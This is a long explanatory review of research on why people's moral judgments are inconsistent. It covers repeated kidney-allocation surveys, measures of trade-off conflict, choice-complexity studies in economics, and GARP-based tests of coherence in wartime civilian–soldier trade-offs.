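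Boerstler and colleagues also looked for features of a comparison that predicted instability. The number of factors on which the two patients differed explained little, but the closeness of their scores, which were estimated from participants' own answers, explained more. For controversial comparisons, the Spearman correlation between closeness and instability was 0.54. This statistic measures how well two rankings match, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Squaring it shows that closeness accounts for about 29% of the variation in ranks.

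Unstable answers took longer as well. If careless clicking had caused most of the changes, they should have been quicker.

### One against seven, two against two, four against four

Keswani and colleagues varied the trade-offs deliberately. They described every patient by the same eight factors:

- number of child dependents
- years of life gained from the transplant
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
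- past violent crimes
- obesity level
- weekly hours of work possible after the transplant
- years on the waiting list
- chance of rejecting the kidney

The six comparisons that they repeated in every session came in three types:

| Type | Label | Factors favouring one patient | Factors favouring the other | Equal factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One against seven | U | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Two against two | V | 2 | 2 | 4 |
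| Four against four | W | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The published values differ slightly from this plan. The factors split six against two in one of the U comparisons and five against three in one of the W comparisons.

The researchers expected difficulty to rise from U to V to W. This makes sense if the number of trade-offs is the number of factors on the weaker side of a comparison, which is 1 for U, 2 for V and 4 for W. But "more trade-offs" could also mean more pairs of factors that pull in opposite directions. By that count, V should be the easiest, with 2 × 2 = 4 pairs, compared with 1 × 7 = 7 for U and 4 × 4 = 16 for W.

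Keswani and colleagues found that participants were most consistent on the two U comparisons. Average response stability, the share of the time participants gave their own most common answer, ranged from about 80% to 94% depending on the comparison. Random answering would have scored 62–66% in this study, so 80% is slightly closer to random than to perfect consistency.

A Kruskal-Wallis test confirmed that stability differed between the six comparisons (H(5) = 222.23, p < 0.001). The test ranks everyone's scores together and checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Dividing H by one less than the number of scores (roughly 2,400) gives a rough effect size of 0.09, so the choice of comparison accounts for about 9% of the variation in ranks. The rest comes from differences between people, their reactions to particular comparisons, and chance.

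### Adding factors while the conflict stays even

The one-against-seven and four-against-four comparisons give the clearest evidence of how balance affects stability. The two patients differ on all eight factors in both, but judgments are less stable when four factors favor each patient than when seven favor one of them.

Patients in the two-against-two comparisons differ on only four factors, half as many as in the one-against-seven comparisons, yet people judge the two-against-two comparisons less consistently. A larger number of differences therefore can't be what makes them harder.

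Neither pairing isolates the effect of adding factors to an even conflict. The closest this design comes is comparing two against two with four against four. Keswani and colleagues report that both types were less stable than one against seven, but they do not report that four against four was less stable than two against two. Their test covers all six comparisons at once, so it cannot show whether these two differ. The study therefore provides no good evidence that doubling the number of conflicting factors makes people less consistent, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

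Even a clear difference between the two types would be hard to interpret, because the researchers changed the size of the differences between patients and the considerations at stake as well as the number of factors. In one of the two-against-two comparisons, patient A is obese and has no children. Patient B has a normal weight and three children, but also has one drink a day and two convictions for violent crime. The patients are otherwise identical, so the choice depends largely on how someone weighs B's children against B's convictions. In one of the four-against-four comparisons, B again has two convictions, but A has two children and B has four. The patients also differ by five years of life gained, two years on the waiting list and one percentage point in the chance of rejection.

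Participants saw eight factors for each patient in every comparison, including those where half of the factors were equal. The design therefore can't show whether people would be more consistent if they saw only four factors.

### How close the patients seem to the person choosing

To look for causes that a count of factors would miss, Keswani and colleagues ran a regression that predicts each person's stability on each repeated comparison from three measures. They define difficulty as:

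difficulty = −|score of A − score of B|

Difficulty is 0 when the scores are tied and becomes more negative as the gap between them widens. The researchers estimated each participant's weights only from comparisons that appeared once, so the repeated answers did not affect the difficulty measure.

Each extra unit of difficulty lowered predicted stability by 4.3 percentage points. In the invented example from the first section, the gap between the patients is 0.4 when A has one dependent and 1.8 when A has two. The second dependent therefore lowers difficulty by 1.4 units, and the regression predicts that stability will rise by about 6 points (1.4 × 4.3). The Bradley-Terry model predicts a much bigger change, with the chance of choosing A rising from 60% to 86%. One likely reason is that the regression fits a straight line to a relationship that must level off as stability approaches 100%.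 Another is that the researchers estimated the weights from noisy answers, and imprecise weights weaken any relationship with stability.

The regression also includes a measure of how widely a person spreads their attention across factors. The researchers estimated each factor's share of the total influence on a person's choices and calculated the entropy of those shares:

entropy = −(sum over factors of share × ln share)

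Someone who uses a single factor has an entropy of 0, while equal use of two factors gives 0.69 and equal use of four gives 1.39. Each additional unit of entropy lowered predicted stability by 11.7 points, so a person who relied equally on four factors would be about 8 points less stable than one who relied equally on two.

This pattern could mean that weighing more factors makes people inconsistent, but inconsistency could also make people appear to weigh more factors. If someone clicks at random, the fitted model will assign small accidental weights to all eight factors, and the resulting high entropy will make it seem that the person used every one of them.

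The measure of difficulty has a similar weakness. Random answers shrink a person's estimated weights towards zero, which makes every pair of patients look close. Keswani and colleagues found that greater difficulty went with lower stability within each of the six comparisons. But everyone sees the same two patients in a given comparison, so the pattern could arise because some people see the patients as closer than others do, or because some people answer erratically in every comparison. The regression gives each participant their own baseline, which helps to separate these explanations, but not completely.

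Slower average responses also went with lower stability, as in the earlier kidney study. After the regression accounted for all three measures, the remaining differences between people were statistically significant, but those between the six comparisons were not. The regression therefore detected no effect of the pattern of trade-offs beyond what the three measures captured, though with only six comparisons it could easily have missed one.

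### Why an even conflict might unsettle an answer

Participants in the kidney surveys had to choose a patient. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) argue that forcing a choice may produce inconsistent answers even from people whose values don't change. They model a person as having several priorities, each with its own ranking of the possible decision rules, and they don't assume that the person can always trade one priority off against another. Someone who must choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers may feel strongly about both and have no way to decide, while someone who must choose between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag has no reason to prefer either. Both people may answer arbitrarily, and a Bradley-Terry model would give the two options in each case almost equal scores.

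If this is right, the number of factors may matter less than whether each side has a strong priority. A choice that weighs three children against two violent crimes could be harder than one with a long list of minor differences.

Flanigan and Si also describe priorities that a single comparison can't express, such as not wanting a rule to harm one group disproportionately. A person with that priority might sometimes give the kidney to the patient with convictions and sometimes to the other patient, so that people with convictions don't lose every time. An analyst would record this as instability, although the person is following a consistent policy. The argument rests on a formal model and simulations, so it shows that such cases are possible but not how common they are among real respondents.

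People may also be working out what a factor means while they answer. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study by many of the same researchers who ran the kidney surveys, describes two participants who, when they had to give reasons, changed their opinion on whether dependents matter. Another said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then started using it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Participants could also contradict themselves by filling in missing information differently at different times. Extra factors plausibly give people more to reinterpret, but the interviews did not test this.

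### How far the kidney results reach

The Kruskal-Wallis test's p-value is tiny because the study had 404 participants, but only six comparisons were repeated, two of each type. The test is strong evidence that those six comparisons differ in stability, and much weaker evidence about one-against-seven comparisons in general. If type made no difference, the two U comparisons would still be the two most stable of the six by chance one time in 15.

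The sacrificial dilemmas all had the same trade-off, yet their reversal rates ranged from 8% to 20%, so content alone can affect how often people contradict themselves. By the same formula as before, those rates correspond to people giving their less frequent answer about 4–11% of the time, a range about half as wide as the 6–20% in the kidney study.

How the researchers selected the six comparisons may have exaggerated the differences. They tested 17 candidates on 67 people in a pilot and chose comparisons with a wide range of agreement between respondents. Stability tends to be higher where people agree, so this choice probably also widened the range of stability.

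Most people who started the study are missing from the results. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 of those completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. People who stayed were presumably more conscientious than people who dropped out, so judgments in the general population may be less stable. The effect of dropout on the gap between easy and hard comparisons is harder to guess. Careless people might be inconsistent about everything, which would shrink the gap, or they might judge obvious cases consistently and guess at the rest, which would widen it.

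Keswani and colleagues also point out that their participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices. Transplant doctors may have settled rules for cases that baffle laypeople. People would probably think harder if a real patient's life depended on the answer, but that might not make them more consistent. In both kidney studies, longer response times went with less stable answers, most likely because hard cases take longer, and those cases would still be hard if the patients were real.

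### Has anyone varied the number of factors directly?

No published experiment seems to have varied the number of factors in a moral choice, kept the conflict equally balanced, and asked the same people the same question twice. Stronger evidence that people are less consistent when options are evenly matched comes from outside ethics. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports that people's choices between phone plans were inconsistent around 5% of the time when one plan was better in almost every respect, and more than four times as often when the plans' advantages were most evenly matched.

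The closest evidence on the number of factors comes from factorial surveys, in which people judge short descriptions called vignettes. *Complexity, Learning Effects and Plausibility of Vignettes in the Factorial Survey Design* (Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig, 2009) tested how the number of factors in a vignette affects responses. When vignettes were very complex, respondents took fewer factors into account, but their judgments were just as consistent. They also considered fewer factors when vignettes described rare or impossible situations. This could matter for the kidney studies too, because Keswani and colleagues drew the factors for most of their patients independently at random, which can produce odd combinations.

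Consistency in factorial surveys usually means how closely a person's ratings follow one set of weights, not whether they give the same answer twice. This measure can confuse noise with interactions, as additive models do. The result still suggests why extra factors might not make people contradict themselves more often. A respondent who faces twelve factors may cope by ignoring eight of them, and a rule based on the other four is easy to repeat. The answers would then be stable but omit considerations the person might have cared about, and repeating the question would not reveal the omission.

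## Is the cause the number of factors, the conflict among them, or a near tie?

People could contradict themselves on a complicated scenario for at least three reasons. The first is overload, where the scenario has more factors than they can keep in mind, so they miss a few, and not necessarily the same few each time. The second is conflict, where they take in every factor but find it hard to weigh one option's advantages against the other's. The third is a near tie, where they weigh the factors reasonably well but the options come out so close that a slight change in the weighing reverses the answer.

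The cause affects both how to correct an inconsistency and how serious it is. Shorter descriptions should help when people are overloaded by the number of factors, but may do nothing about conflict among them. A reversal in a near tie is fairly harmless by the person's own standards, because they consider the options almost equally good. Conflict could lead people to pick an option they would consider clearly worse if they could weigh all the factors correctly.

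Scenarios with more factors usually have more conflict too, so it takes some care to separate the explanations. Suppose three factors favour patient A, one favours patient B, and each is worth one point, which puts A two points ahead. Here is how a change to this comparison should affect its difficulty:

| Change | Overload | Conflict | Near tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a factor on which the patients are equal | Harder | Same | Same |
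| Add a factor that favours A | Harder | Easier | Easier |
| Add a factor that favours B | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| Add one factor on each side | Harder | Harder | Same |
| Double the number of factors on each side | Harder | Same | Easier |
| Halve the size of every difference | Same | Same | Harder |

Adding one factor on each side keeps A two points ahead, so a closer tie can't explain any loss of consistency. Adding only a factor that favours B would be less useful for finding the cause, because every explanation predicts the same result.

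### A measure of conflict

The predictions for conflict in the table come from a measure that the economists Cassidy Shubatt and Jeffrey Yang propose in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, the source of the phone-plan result in the previous section:

ease of comparison = |difference in total value| ÷ sum over factors of |difference in value on that factor|

The value of a factor is its amount multiplied by its weight. The ratio is 0 when the options tie and 1 when one option is at least as good as the other on every factor and better on some. Shubatt and Yang illustrate it with options that have three equally weighted factors:

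| Comparison | Difference on each factor | Difference in total | Sum of absolute differences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 7, 9) against (3, 15, 5) | +7, −8, +4 | 3 | 19 | 3/19 = 0.16 |
| (3, 14, 9) against (3, 15, 5) | 0, −1, +4 | 3 | 5 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

The better option is worth three points more in both comparisons. But in the top row a person has to weigh gains of 11 against a loss of 8, and in the bottom row only a gain of 4 against a loss of 1. The measure therefore predicts that the bottom comparison is easier, even though both are equally close to a tie.

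If the better option's advantages add up to P and its disadvantages to Q, the ratio is (P − Q) ÷ (P + Q), which depends only on the proportion between P and Q. When advantages outweigh disadvantages by three to one, the ratio is 1/2, whether they come from three factors against one, six against two, or one large difference against one small one. The number of factors has no effect of its own, so if overload is important, this measure won't detect it.

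Suppose that, of the two patients above, A would gain more years of life, has waited longer and has a dependent, while B could work more hours. The ratio is then 2/4. If the survey adds each patient's chance of rejecting the kidney and A's is lower, the ratio rises to 3/5 and the verdict should get easier. If B's chance is lower, the ratio drops to 1/5 and the verdict should get harder. Adding the same factor can therefore make judgments more or less consistent. When all factors count equally, the ratio is 0 for both two factors against two and four against four, which fits the kidney study, since it did not report a difference between those comparisons.

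Real respondents don't weight factors equally, so counting the factors on each side is only a rough guide to how close a case is. If B's capacity for work mattered three times as much as each of A's three advantages, A and B would be exactly tied.

The ratio also depends on how the designer lists the factors. Suppose A supports two children and B supports one elderly parent, and the respondent weighs all dependents equally. If the survey shows only the total number of dependents, A leads by one and the ratio is 1. If it lists children and elderly dependents separately, A leads by two on one line and trails by one on the other, so the ratio falls to 1/3. The patients are the same, but the respondent now has to do the addition that the designer did before.

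### Phone plans, lotteries and delayed payments

Shubatt and Yang tested the measure on 662 choices between phone plans, which had two to four factors such as the monthly fee and the price of data. Each participant made 50 choices from this set and saw ten of them twice. They chose for an imaginary customer whose budget and data use they knew, and could earn a bonus that depended on the money they saved. The researchers therefore knew which plan was objectively better and by exactly how much, which nobody knows when the choice is between two kidney patients.

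They ran a similar experiment with 1,097 choices between payments at different dates, and reanalysed more than a million decisions from earlier experiments on lotteries. They adapted the ratio to compare how the money is spread over time or over possible outcomes. Across the three kinds of choice, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on problems with the most conflict than on those with the least. In the lottery data, inconsistency rose from 16% to nearly 30%.

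Low-ratio problems might produce more inconsistent choices because their options are closer to a tie, so Shubatt and Yang controlled for the value gap between the options. For phone plans, where the gap is the amount of money at stake, moving from a ratio of 0 to a ratio of 1 lowered inconsistency by an estimated 19 percentage points with or without this control. The gap had no detectable effect of its own. For lotteries and delayed payments, they had to estimate the gap from people's decisions. Controlling for it changed the effect from 10 to 11 points for lotteries and from 20 to 17 points for delayed payments, so near ties may account for a little of the effect for delayed payments.

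These checks are evidence against the idea that only the gap matters, but near ties still matter because the gap is the numerator of the ratio. A three-point lead is close when a person has to weigh 19 points of differences, but comfortable when they have to weigh only five. People seem to judge how near a tie is relative to how much they have to weigh, whereas the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap.

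Erratic participants can't explain the result either. Shubatt and Yang gave each person a random selection of problems, so erratic people were no more likely to get the hard ones. This explanation is harder to rule out for the kidney data.

With one version of their model, fitted to the phone-plan choices, the chance of picking the better option is:

P(better option) = 0.91 − 0.41 × (1 − ratio)^2.36

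This curve gives 50% at a tie and 91%, rather than 100%, when one plan wins on everything, because people sometimes make mistakes even then. If judgments about patients followed the same curve, which nobody has tested, people would choose A 83% of the time when three factors favored A and one favored B. A fifth factor would raise this to 86% if it favored A and lower it to 67% if it favored B. Adding one factor to each side instead would lower it from 83% to 75%, even though A would still lead by two factors.

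In the same data, the fitted lines give an error rate of 32% but an inconsistency rate of only 26% as the ratio approaches 0. Random slips would make the inconsistency rate higher than the error rate, because the earlier formula for inconsistency, 2e(1 − e), is greater than the error rate e whenever e is below one half. So some participants probably chose the worse plan more than half the time on some problems and repeated the mistake when asked again. Memory of the earlier answer could also have contributed. Either way, repeating the questions would have revealed only some of the errors.

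A systematic bias could produce repeated mistakes of this kind. Shubatt and Yang compared their model with one in which people underrate large differences on a factor. Their model explained 32–36% of the variation in choices between phone-plan problems, the rival explained 34%, and the two together explained 42%. A standard model in which only the value gap matters explained 0.1%, although that figure partly depends on how widely the gaps varied. Other formulas for the distance between two options fitted about as well as theirs, but wrongly predicted mistakes when one plan was better on every factor. The evidence for conflict as a cause is therefore stronger than the evidence for this exact ratio.

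All of these choices were economic, not moral. Shubatt and Yang suggest that conflict is difficult because people may be unsure how much each factor matters and, even when they are sure, may struggle to add up the advantages and disadvantages. The phone-plan experiment mostly tests the adding up, because the customer's usage determines how much each factor matters. But someone choosing between kidney patients may have no settled view of how many years of life a dependent is worth. That uncertainty could make conflict matter more in moral judgment than in choosing phone plans, but it could also lead people to avoid weighing the factors, for instance by adopting a firm rule.

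### What happens when researchers make the task bigger

Researchers in marketing, transport and environmental economics have long varied the size of choice tasks. Their evidence also comes from outside moral judgment, and most of it doesn't measure consistency by asking the same question twice. Instead, they usually fit a model of people's preferences and estimate how much random error it needs, so interactions between factors can again be mistaken for noise.

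An influential early study, *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods* (DeShazo and Fermo, 2002), used five measures of complexity. Two count the options and the factors, and the other three describe how the factors' values are spread between and within the options. According to *Effect of choice complexity on design efficiency in conjoint choice experiments* (Danthurebandara, Yu and Vandebroek), the study found that more complex questions add noise to people's choices. Because complexity here includes both kinds of measure, the noise could come from overload, conflict, or both.

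Larger surveys don't always produce worse answers. In *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, Chung, Boyer and Han (2011) varied the number of options in each question and the number of questions in each survey. They found that five options and six questions worked best, so respondents did better with a moderate amount of information than with the minimum. This result doesn't show how many factors a kidney survey should include, because the study didn't vary the number of factors.

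*Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates* (Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues, 2005) varied the number of factors in a survey about travel times and costs in Chile, along with the number of options, the number of questions, and the number and range of values each factor could take. All five affected consistency. But a British follow-up, *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates*, found smaller effects than expected, and some of its more complex designs produced less noisy choices. It concluded that respondents coped adequately with large numbers of factors, options and questions.

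A yogurt experiment comes closer to separating the explanations. In *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice*, Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2001) asked 909 Dutch yogurt buyers to make eight choices, each between two yogurts or neither. The yogurts were described by seven factors, including price, fat content and whether the pot was recyclable. Each person then made eight more choices in one of six randomly assigned versions. One version had only three factors, others had more options, another had larger differences between the yogurts, and a control version stayed the same.

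Accuracy, meaning how well choices matched people's estimated preferences, fell when the yogurts were closer in overall value and when their strengths lay on different factors. It did not fall significantly with the number of mental steps the task required, which depends on the number of factors and options. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people notice a long list and put in more effort, but don't notice a difficult trade-off in the same way.

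The finding about near ties is weaker than it looks. The researchers calculated accuracy from the fitted model, in which a bigger gap automatically makes the better yogurt more likely to be chosen unless noise rises enough to offset it. The noise estimates are more informative. They are on an inverse scale, so higher numbers mean steadier choices. In the second set of choices, the estimates average 1.53 for two yogurts with three factors and 1.58 for four yogurts with seven, whereas overload predicts a lower number for the more complex choices. Both are well above the average of 1.08 for the first set. Practice may explain the improvement, which would fit the OECD's point that the effect of a demanding survey depends on whether fatigue or learning is stronger.

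Studies that change several things at once can also make the number of factors look more important than it is. Hensher (2006), in *Revealing Differences in Willingness to Pay*, examined how survey design affected the amount people would pay for a faster journey. When he looked at one design feature at a time, the number of factors and the number of options seemed to matter. When he accounted for all the features together, neither had a systematic effect. He measured average valuations rather than consistency, but the same confusion could arise in studies of consistency. Clayton and colleagues measured consistency directly and found no effect of complexity on reliability.

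Survey designers may create conflict among factors when they try to collect better data. If one patient is ahead on every factor, the answer doesn't show how much a respondent values a year of life relative to a dependent, so statistically efficient surveys favour questions with trade-offs. *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (2008) tested the effect of efficient designs in 44 experiments on products such as pizzas and holidays, varying the number of factors and the size of the differences, and found that people chose less consistently when the design was more efficient. Moral surveys face the same problem, because the comparisons that are most informative about a person's weights are also the ones that person is most likely to answer inconsistently.

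Some economists summarise complexity with a single number, the entropy of the choice probabilities. The formula is the same as for the entropy of attention in the kidney study, with the probability of choosing each option in place of each factor's share. With two options, entropy peaks at 0.69 when a person is equally likely to choose either, and falls to 0 when the choice is certain. Danthurebandara and colleagues use this measure because it reflects the number of options and factors as well as the similarity of the options. But with two options it depends only on the probability of choosing one of them, and in a standard model that probability depends only on the gap between them. Three factors against one and four against two would therefore have the same entropy. A study that finds more noise at high entropy shows that near ties are noisy, but not whether conflict also matters.

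There may be more than one cause. In a survey about health risks, *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* asked people to rate how difficult they found each choice. The usual measures of complexity only partly explained the ratings, which also depended on the combination of how complex the factors were, how close the options were and what mental resources people had. People might manage a long list of factors when one option is much better than the others, but not when the options are close.

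### Does complexity change the weights as well as the noise?

If complexity only adds noise, the relative importance of the factors should stay the same. In a standard choice model, noise shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, so the ratio between any two weights does not change. Willingness to pay is one such ratio, the weight on a feature divided by the weight on money. Caussade and colleagues found that complexity made choices noisier but had no systematic effect on willingness to pay.

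Chung and colleagues, however, found that the number of options and questions could change willingness to pay. In *Complexity effects in choice experiments-based models*, Dellaert, Donkers and van Soest studied the number of options, the number of factors and the closeness of the best options together. They found that complexity affected the amount of error, people's decision strategies and the values they appeared to place on things. If so, a researcher who learns someone's weights from simple scenarios can't assume that the person will apply them to complicated ones. Collecting more answers wouldn't help, because averaging them doesn't remove the effect of a change in strategy.

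An ordinary statistical effect can easily look like a change in weights. In *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024), respondents chose between political candidates described by two, four, six, eight or ten factors. Each respondent made six choices, all with the same number of factors. The effect of a candidate's gender on the choice shrank as the number of factors grew.

Respondents may have been paying less attention to each factor. But gender's effect could shrink even if its weight stayed the same. Suppose being a woman adds 0.4 to the log-odds of choosing a candidate. If the candidates are otherwise equal, this raises her chance from 50% to 60%. If her tax policy already adds 3, it raises her chance only from 95% to 97%. The more factors there are, the more often the others largely decide the choice. Respondents who see only gender and age may also guess a candidate's policies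 from her gender, which they don't need to do once the survey describes those policies.

### Simplifying the question

People may not weigh every factor a survey shows them. *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity* used eye tracking in two laboratory experiments, with 109 and 117 participants in the United States, and found that people skipped single factors and sometimes whole options, and that they skipped more factors when there were more options. In the choice experiments from *Attribute consideration under varying information load (replication data)*, the number of factors ignored depended on the size of the task and on how far the values were from what people were used to.

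Ignoring some factors is often sensible. According to *discrete choice in marketing through the lens of rational inattention* (2023), people do it because processing information takes effort, and they decide what to ignore from easily seen features of the question, such as how widely the options differ on a factor. Such a respondent might consider years of life gained when the patients differ by twenty years and ignore it when they differ by two. They could answer the same question identically every time, while the weight they seemed to give each year changed from one question to the next. To an analyst, that would look like unstable values or an interaction.

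Whether simplifying makes people more consistent depends on whether they simplify in the same way each time. Suppose a respondent thinks five factors matter equally, and three favour A while two favour B. By the respondent's own standards A should get the kidney, but the ratio is only 1/5, so the choice is hard. If they look at the same single factor every time, they will never contradict themselves. But if they pick one factor at random each time, they will choose A 60% of the time, and their answers to two showings of the comparison will agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, barely above the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

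Someone who always looks at the same single factor can answer consistently but against their own view of what matters. If that factor is one of the two that favour B, they will give B the kidney every time. Their response stability will be 100%, and a model fitted to their answers will give the other four factors no weight.

Researchers could ask respondents which factors they ignored, but the answers can be misleading. In a doctoral thesis, Contu considers the possibility that factors people say they ignored may simply have been less important to them, and uses their statements about importance to distinguish the two cases. In a moral survey, it is more useful to ask whether the person thinks a factor should count. If someone skips the line about a patient's past crimes because they say it should make no difference, they are applying a principle, and the zero weight is correct. But if someone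 says dependents matter a great deal and their verdicts never change with the number of dependents, they have probably stopped reading that line to save effort. Researchers who kept only the most stable respondents would include this person and might drop someone who tried to weigh all five factors.

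## How coherent are moral judgments across a whole set of scenarios?

A person can answer every question the same way each time and still hold views that don't fit together. The simplest case, given in the first section, is someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Economists have a more demanding test for this kind of inconsistency, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces GARP to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work on what people's purchases reveal about their preferences. The test also works for moral judgments if the scenarios offer different amounts of things that everyone wants more of, such as lives saved.

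### A contradiction between two different questions

Suppose a country is certain to win a war and has to decide how to end it. Fighting on the battlefield will kill soldiers. Bombing the enemy's cities will kill civilians but end the war sooner, so fewer soldiers will die. The country can also do some of each. Here are two such wars, with lives in millions:

| | Options (civilians spared, soldiers saved) |
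|---|---|
| First war | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4) or (0, 6) |
| Second war | (2, 0), (1, 3) or (0, 7) |

Someone chooses (0, 6) in the first war and (1, 3) in the second. These answers contradict each other:

1. In the first war, the person could have had (1, 4) but chose (0, 6), so they consider (0, 6) at least as right as (1, 4).
2. (1, 4) is better than (1, 3), because it saves another million soldiers and spares just as many civilians. So (0, 6) must be better than (1, 3).
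3. In the second war, the person could have had (0, 7) but chose (1, 3), so they consider (1, 3) at least as right as (0, 7).
4. (0, 7) is better than (0, 6), so (1, 3) must be better than (0, 6), which contradicts step 2.

This person would kill every civilian when each death saves two soldiers, but spare some when each death saves more than three. GARP rules out contradictions like this, including ones that appear only when the analyst links answers to three or more scenarios.

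Repeating the questions would not reveal the problem, because the person might give the same two answers every week and have a response stability of 100%. Conversely, someone who chooses (2, 2) in the first war today and (1, 4) tomorrow has changed their answer without violating GARP, since they could find the two outcomes equally right.

GARP also avoids a weakness of additive models because it allows factors to interact. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some consistent ranking could have produced it, a result that *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) builds on. The ranking doesn't have to be additive, so a judge who multiplies the number of civilians spared by the number of soldiers saved will satisfy GARP.

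### Twenty-one wars

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) used 21 wars of this kind, including the two above. The study recruited 1,745 American adults online and asked them to choose what they felt was morally right. Between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Fifteen wars offered at least one compromise, and the other six offered only the two extremes.

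Every participant judged all 21 wars under two descriptions. In the baseline description, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, 845 participants read that the civilians had supported the war, and 900 read that the soldiers had volunteered.

In the baseline, 71% of participants had no GARP violations. The figure was 77% when the civilians supported the war and 78% when the soldiers had volunteered. The researchers compared these results with several kinds of simulated participant. The baseline figures were:

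| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who made compromises | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated agents that only track incentives | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Coherent participants with one random mistake added | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The agents that track incentives respond to the numbers as participants did on average, so they kill more civilians when each death saves more soldiers. The researchers created each agent by drawing its answer to each war at random from those that real people had given, so its 21 answers come from many different people. Mixing people's answers would produce contradictions wherever they disagreed, even if each person were perfectly coherent. The median of 45 violations shows that each participant's answers fit together far better than a mixture of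 other people's, but the median probably overstates how incoherent one person would be if they reacted to incentives without a consistent ranking.

The 71% figure also somewhat overstates how coherent the judgments are, because choosing the same extreme in every war cannot violate GARP. About a fifth of participants (367) did this under both descriptions. The participants who compromised under at least one description, 71% of the sample, are a better test. Between 58% and 64% of them had no violations, depending on the description, and about 90% had seven or fewer.

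The number of violations doesn't show how many mistakes someone made, because a single random mistake often caused no violations in the simulations but caused 23 or more in about 5% of them. Participants with no violations may therefore still have made mistakes. If nearly half of participants had made one random mistake each and the rest had made none, 71% would still have had no violations. But about 11% would have had more than seven, compared with the 6% who actually did. People's actual mistakes may have been milder than random ones, as they would be if people mostly wavered between options that seemed almost equally right. High coherence is thus compatible with occasional reversals between such options.

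*Rational moral intuitions*, an earlier conference poster by Barbato, Cosmides and colleagues (2017), reports lower figures for what appears to be the same data. In the poster, 49% of participants made no violations when the soldiers were unwilling, and 64% made none when they were willing. The researchers may have changed how they counted violations. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but even 49% is far better than chance.

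### A new ranking for each description

Guzmán and colleagues propose that people have a "moral trade-off system" that works without conscious effort. When moral values conflict, the system weights each one and builds a temporary ranking of the possible outcomes, from least to most right. It then selects the highest-ranked outcome that is available. If the description of the scenario changes, the ranking can change too.

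To estimate the average ranking, the researchers fitted a formula to participants' average answers. In slightly simplified form, it is:

rightness = √(w × civilians spared) + √((1 − w) × soldiers saved)

Here w is the weight on civilians. Because of the square roots, each extra life of one kind adds less than the one before, so a compromise can score higher than either extreme. The baseline weight was 0.61, which implies saving about 49% of the soldiers in a war that puts 6 million soldiers or 4 million civilians at risk. The weight was 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, which implies saving about 27% of them, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, which implies saving about 61%.

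This shift is an interaction, not an inconsistency, because the importance of sparing civilians depends on who was willing to fight. The shifts were also orderly. In otherwise identical wars, 69% of participants never spared more civilians who supported the war than civilians who opposed it, and never saved more volunteers than conscripts. Some of these participants gave the same extreme answer throughout, so they could not break the pattern. Excluding them, the figure was 62%.

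Between descriptions, 78% of participants changed some answers. Of these, 63–72% had no violations within each description, and 49% had none in either. These results show that people can change their answers with the description while remaining coherent within each one. Guzmán and colleagues also take them as evidence that people build a new ranking on the spot, but a permanent ranking that included willingness as a factor would produce the same answers.

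Studies that change how people answer but keep the moral facts the same provide better evidence that people work out some rankings as they go. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) found that moral judgments can reverse when people do a different task, and concluded that people sometimes construct them in the moment. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found a similar pattern across three studies with 500 people in total. Participants compared a more effective treatment with one that gave patients a better quality of life. They gave effectiveness more priority in matching tasks than when they chose between the treatments or rated them. In a matching task, people typically fill in a missing number to make two options equally good.

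Adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others can also make that other option more popular, which psychologists call an attraction effect. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) reports such effects in ethical choices. The war study couldn't have detected them, because none of its options was worse than another in the same war on both counts. The study also had participants answer in only one way, so those who were coherent throughout might have ranked the outcomes differently if the researchers had asked them to rate each one.

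If people build temporary rankings, they might build a different one for the same description a week later. Participants in the war study finished in about 15 minutes, so the study can't show whether that happens. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, the participants who changed their answers could have been coherent within each session but contradicted themselves between sessions.

### The dispute with Joshua Greene

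Guzmán and colleagues also present their results as evidence against psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory of moral judgment. According to this theory, in a dilemma like the footbridge case, an emotional response against pushing the man conflicts with reasoning about costs and benefits, which favours saving five lives. Fiery Cushman and Greene had suggested that the emotional response acts as an absolute demand, which people can't weigh against other values, but they called the idea speculative and asked for tests of it.

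If they were right, people should want to kill either no civilians or as many as it takes to save all the soldiers. But participants who made compromises chose one 58% of the time when one was available, which is too often to be explained by slips.

In *The dual-process theory of moral judgment*, a letter to the journal that published the study, Greene (2023) replied that the theory doesn't deny that people can compromise. His opponents report that he also said the theory allows people to respond to incentives, and that he cited his earlier research on how people combine emotional aversion with an assessment of the consequences. Greene's case for two processes also rests on findings from patients with brain injuries, which the war study doesn't challenge. Patients with damage to one region are much more likely than other people to approve of sacrificing one person to save several, and patients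 with damage to another region are much less likely to.

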